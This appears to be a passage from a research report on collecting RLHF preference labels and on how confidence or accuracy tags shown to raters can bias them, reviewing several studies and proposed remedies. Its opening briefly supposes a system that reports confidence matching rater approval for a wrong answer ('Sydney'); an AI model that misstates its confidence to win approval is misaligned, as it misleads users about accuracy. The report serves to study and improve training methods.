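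These results concern incentives, so they don't guarantee that training will find the best strategy. The system also has to learn how likely its answers are to be right. The analysis assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, which suits mathematics and factual questions better than advice or creative writing.

Preference labels can't fill that gap. If a developer counted an answer as right whenever raters chose it, a system would do best by stating the probability that raters would choose its answer. If 62% of raters chose "Sydney" over "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, a system that answered "Sydney" would do best by stating 62% confidence, although the answer is wrong.

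## How should preference labels be collected?

Developers can limit the effect of confidence and accuracy claims before training by changing what raters see and what question they answer. The simplest change is to hide tags. This has some experimental support, but only from experiments on tags that name an author. The other measures are only proposals or have been tested for other purposes.

### What developers disclose

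Outsiders can see that compar:IA hides the models' names until after the vote, but they usually can't tell what paid raters saw. Papers about paid raters mostly describe how the developers chose and instructed them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares several of the best-known papers and finds very different approaches.

OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to match their own preferences. They used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases, and generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them by agreement. DeepMind's researchers asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

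Coyne's comparison covers how developers choose raters, instruct them, check their work and combine their answers. It doesn't cover what appears beside a response, so it is still unclear how often paid raters see model names, confidence scores or notes about accuracy.

Some developers tell raters what to ignore. Raters for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) had to disregard safety when they scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 on the quality, clarity and completeness of the information. A developer could also ask raters to disregard confidence tags, but this may not work. Hosking and colleagues told raters to ignore the prompt when judging facts, and the raters didn't fully do so.

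D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preferences is partly a form of survey research, and that developers fall short of that field's standards. They read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selects and instructs raters. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether a deployed system reflects a range of views. Their evidence comes from one company and isn't about tags, but the complaint applies to tags too. Survey researchers normally publish the exact question, because its wording can change the answers. Unless developers likewise publish what raters were shown, outsiders can't check preference labels for a framing effect.

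### Changing preferences on purpose

The most direct evidence that collection methods matter comes from a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) wanted people's choices to fit the formula that a training algorithm assumes. They taught participants how a delivery vehicle earns and loses points on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

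There are at least two sensible ways to compare routes. One is to add up the points the vehicle earns along the way, which the researchers call partial return. The other is regret, which measures how much worse the route is than the best possible driving. When moves have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the number of points earned along the route and V is the most the vehicle can still earn from a given square.

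Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so V(start) is 45. Route A takes three moves, picks up two coins and ends six moves from the goal. It earns −1 and V(end) is 44, so its regret is 2. Route B takes three moves straight towards the goal. It earns −3 and V(end) is 48, so its regret is 0. Route A therefore has a partial return 2 points higher than B's, but also 2 points more regret. If choices follow the logistic formula, 88% of people will choose A if they judge by partial return, and 12% will if they judge by regret.

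The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three experiments, each with a control group. In the first, they displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. Developers couldn't do this in ordinary training, because they don't know the true rewards. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

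In a follow-up to the training experiment, people were taught a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Training | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | p < 0.01 | No meaningful shift |
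| Changing the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | Not significant |

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule already, so training had less room to improve on them.

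The p-values for the small groups probably overstate the evidence. Each person in the training experiment made 50 comparisons, and the tests appear to treat every comparison as independent. If each person's choices correlate at 0.1 with each other, 500 comparisons by ten people provide about as much information as 85 independent ones. The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, so training may not explain the whole shift.

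In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, which distinguishes regret from a third rule based on the change in expected total reward. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to move their preferences towards this third rule. The shift towards it wasn't significant, but the same people's preferences moved significantly towards regret (p < 0.05). With so few people and several comparisons, this could be chance. If the effect is real, a seemingly harmless change in wording moved preferences in a direction the researchers didn't intend.

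The changes also affected what an algorithm learned. The researchers fitted reward functions to the choices and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving. Choices made after an intervention usually gave better results than the control group's, even when the intervention changed only the question. The clearest exception was training in partial return, which did comparatively poorly. The researchers judged these results by comparing performance curves, without a formal test.

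If developers can change people's preferences on purpose through the display, the training and the question, they can also change them by accident. Every collection method includes a display and a question, even if nobody chose them carefully. The stated purpose of the labels may also matter, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their judgments when they believed the judgments would train a system.

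The displayed numbers are the closest thing in these experiments to a tag, but they were correct and directly relevant to the game, so it was reasonable for people to use them. People might have reacted less to a vague "high confidence". The researchers also note that their rules for comparing routes mostly coincide when people judge single chatbot answers, so the same interventions may have less effect there.

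### Hiding tags or varying them

These are the main measures a developer could take when collecting labels.

| Measure | Evidence on framing effects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide tags | Tested with author tags, not confidence tags | Loses any true information in the tag |
| Show tags at random and record it | Proposed; no test on a reward model | Some raters do without the tag |
| Judge correctness first | Proposed; untested with tags | More time per label |
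| Rate separate dimensions | Proposed; untested with tags | More raters, and a choice of weights |
| Use test questions | Tested for careless rating, not for tags | Finding verified answers |
| Audit rating conditions | Proposed; no results yet | Detailed records about workers |

Hiding a tag from raters takes almost no effort and prevents it from influencing them. It may also help them judge the content, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were better at spotting fallacies without a human-author tag.

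Raters can still see claims of confidence or accuracy inside a response when tags are hidden. A developer could delete "I am certain" and "I think" from responses before showing them to raters, but the reward model would then have no evidence of how people judge those phrases. It might still penalise hedges because of what it learned from other text, and raters would have had no chance to reward justified hedges.

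A developer who wants to keep a tag can hide it in a random share of comparisons and record whether each rater saw it. Unlike swapping tags between answers, this doesn't show raters false claims. It also separates the effect of the tag from the effect of confident wording, even if the two always appear together. Suppose confident responses win 73% of comparisons when the tag is visible and 55% when it is hidden. The log-odds are 0.99 and 0.20, so the strength of the tag is 0.79. The remaining 0.20 comes from the responses themselves, including their wording. The developer can then correct for the tag when fitting the reward model, as described earlier.

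In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, hiding the tag in only 10,000 would be enough to estimate the preference rate without tags to within about 1 percentage point, if the judgments were independent. But nobody appears to have shown that a reward model corrected in this way produces better answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build similar checks into every preference dataset by repeating items in different sessions, including equivalent items with different wording, randomising the presentation, and asking several questions about the same concept. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference that is worth learning. But when the variation comes from something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses, they advise fixing the collection method or screening raters rather than treating the choices as a weak preference.

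Showing raters the same item again wouldn't reveal the effect of a confidence tag unless the tag changed between showings. If the answer "Sydney" is tagged "high confidence" every time, a rater who follows tags will choose it every time and look consistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't remove that rater.

### Asking about correctness

A rater could say which response is correct before seeing any tag, and then choose the better one overall. This would make the rater think about the facts first and give the developer a judgment of correctness that the tag couldn't have affected. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores followed factual errors more closely when raters had just searched for errors, but nobody has tested this procedure with tags.

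Fact-checking also makes each comparison take longer. At $12 an hour, a comparison that takes a minute and a half costs 30 cents. Adding three minutes of fact-checking would raise that to 90 cents, so the same budget would buy a third as many labels. The extra cost may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for poems.

Coyne goes further and recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities, often from different people. He argues that developers may want raters to extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community standards, or decide on behalf of the public. A company might reasonably want raters to apply its own view of whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. But whether a medicine dose is correct is a question of fact, so the company should ask people who know about medicine. An instruction to check that responses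 are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views.

This approach would let a developer show an accuracy tag to some raters and hide it from those who judge only style. It would also make it clearer when a tag removes the benefit of asking several people. If five raters judge a fact independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they all follow a tag that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single rater would be.

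Coyne acknowledges that separate processes need more computing power and that someone has to decide how much each quality counts. He replies that any single score already contains such a decision, but leaves it unstated. He also cites earlier work in which ratings of separate aspects gave better results than overall ratings. His own paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. He calls for research on how instructions affect raters.

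A more serious problem is that tone can also sway accuracy ratings, as Hosking and colleagues found. If confident wording raises accuracy ratings by 0.5 points without affecting style ratings, and accuracy counts for 30% of the total score, confident wording adds 0.15 points to the total. If the developer raises the weight of accuracy to 70% to reward truth, confident wording adds 0.35 points. Separating accuracy from style can therefore increase the bias toward confident wording unless the accuracy ratings are reliable.

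One possible remedy is to show accuracy raters only the factual claims, in plain wording. "Sydney. I am certain." would become "Sydney is the capital of Australia." This remedy is also untested, and somebody would have to extract the claims without losing important caveats.

### Questions with known answers

Companies often mix questions with known answers into paid work to check that people are paying attention. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that such questions for preference tasks should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. Their method selects the pairs for which an existing reward model predicts people's preference with the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

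They then tested 90 raters on Prolific. Some of the test questions were realistic ones made with this method, while others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared raters who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger with the realistic test questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters.

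The experiment had no tags, and test questions chosen this way might be poor at detecting a tag's influence. A reward model is most certain about pairs with a large margin, where a tag changes few choices, so a rater who follows tags only when unsure could pass every test and still follow them on all the difficult questions. If the model scores confident wording higher, the "known" answer may also be wrong for some of these pairs.

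A better test for this purpose would use facts that experts have checked but many raters don't know, with the tag placed by coin toss. Someone who always follows the tag has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten such questions right. But honest raters who don't know the facts would fail too, so the developer should check whether mistakes follow the tag, not just count them. The developer would also have to exclude these questions from training and tell raters afterwards that some of the tags were false.

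Raters who are paid a bonus for passing can also reduce their effort until they only just pass, if the pass mark is fixed and the test is long enough to be precise. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that, when the bonus scheme keeps effort at the level the company wants, the variance in who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. If this rate held exactly, going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the variance by a little over half. If effort didn't depend on the scheme, the variance would fall exponentially as n increased.

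### Auditing the conditions of rating

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether working conditions have affected preference labels. They worry that distressing material and heavy workloads might change what raters reward. They suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, differ by topic, or change suddenly when a company updates its instructions. An auditor could look for a similar sudden shift on the date a tag first appeared on the screen.

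Such a comparison would be weaker than showing the tag at random, because the prompts, models or workforce may have changed at the same time. Raters who work for the same contractor may also share habits. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

The necessary records are also hard to get, because public datasets often lack reliable rater identities and almost never include workloads or breaks. Outsiders could therefore carry out only the part of the audit that examines AI systems instead of raters. They would give a system 200 prompts, collect at least five responses to each, and measure features such as how quickly a response offers emotional validation. This could reveal an unusual style but not why raters rewarded it. The planned pilot would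 test only whether these measurements work, and it has no results yet.

For tags, a much smaller record would be enough: the exact text of each tag, where it appeared, when the rater saw it, and the system's criteria for showing it. Collecting this doesn't require monitoring anyone's emotional state, though linking labels to individual raters still raises privacy questions.

### When to keep a tag

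A tag is most worth keeping when it is informative and raters know how informative it is. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people's answers improved much more when the stated confidence fitted the recommendation.

In the earlier example of an informative tag, exactly one answer has the tag in 44% of pairs, and that answer is right 73% of the time. In the other 56%, the tag doesn't distinguish the two answers. A rater who knows nothing about the subject can follow the tag where it helps and guess on the rest, and will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. But the developer could get the same 60% without a rater, by using the tag directly and tossing a coin for the rest.

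A rater with some knowledge adds more. Suppose the rater would be right 60% of the time without the tag, and their mistakes are independent of the system's. If they follow the tag when only one answer has it and their own judgment otherwise, they will be right about 66% of the time. The developer could reach the same accuracy by hiding the tag from the rater and combining it with their choice afterwards. This preserves the rater's own opinion, so the developer can give the tag less weight if it later proves unreliable.

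Showing raters an accuracy tag is better than combining it with their ratings afterwards if they can judge when to trust it. A nurse can't do much with a bare "verified accurate", but if a note names the drug guide behind a dose, she can check the dose or notice that the guide is out of date. A developer could record her choice before and after showing her the note. If she changes her mind, the developer can ask whether she found an error or deferred to the note.
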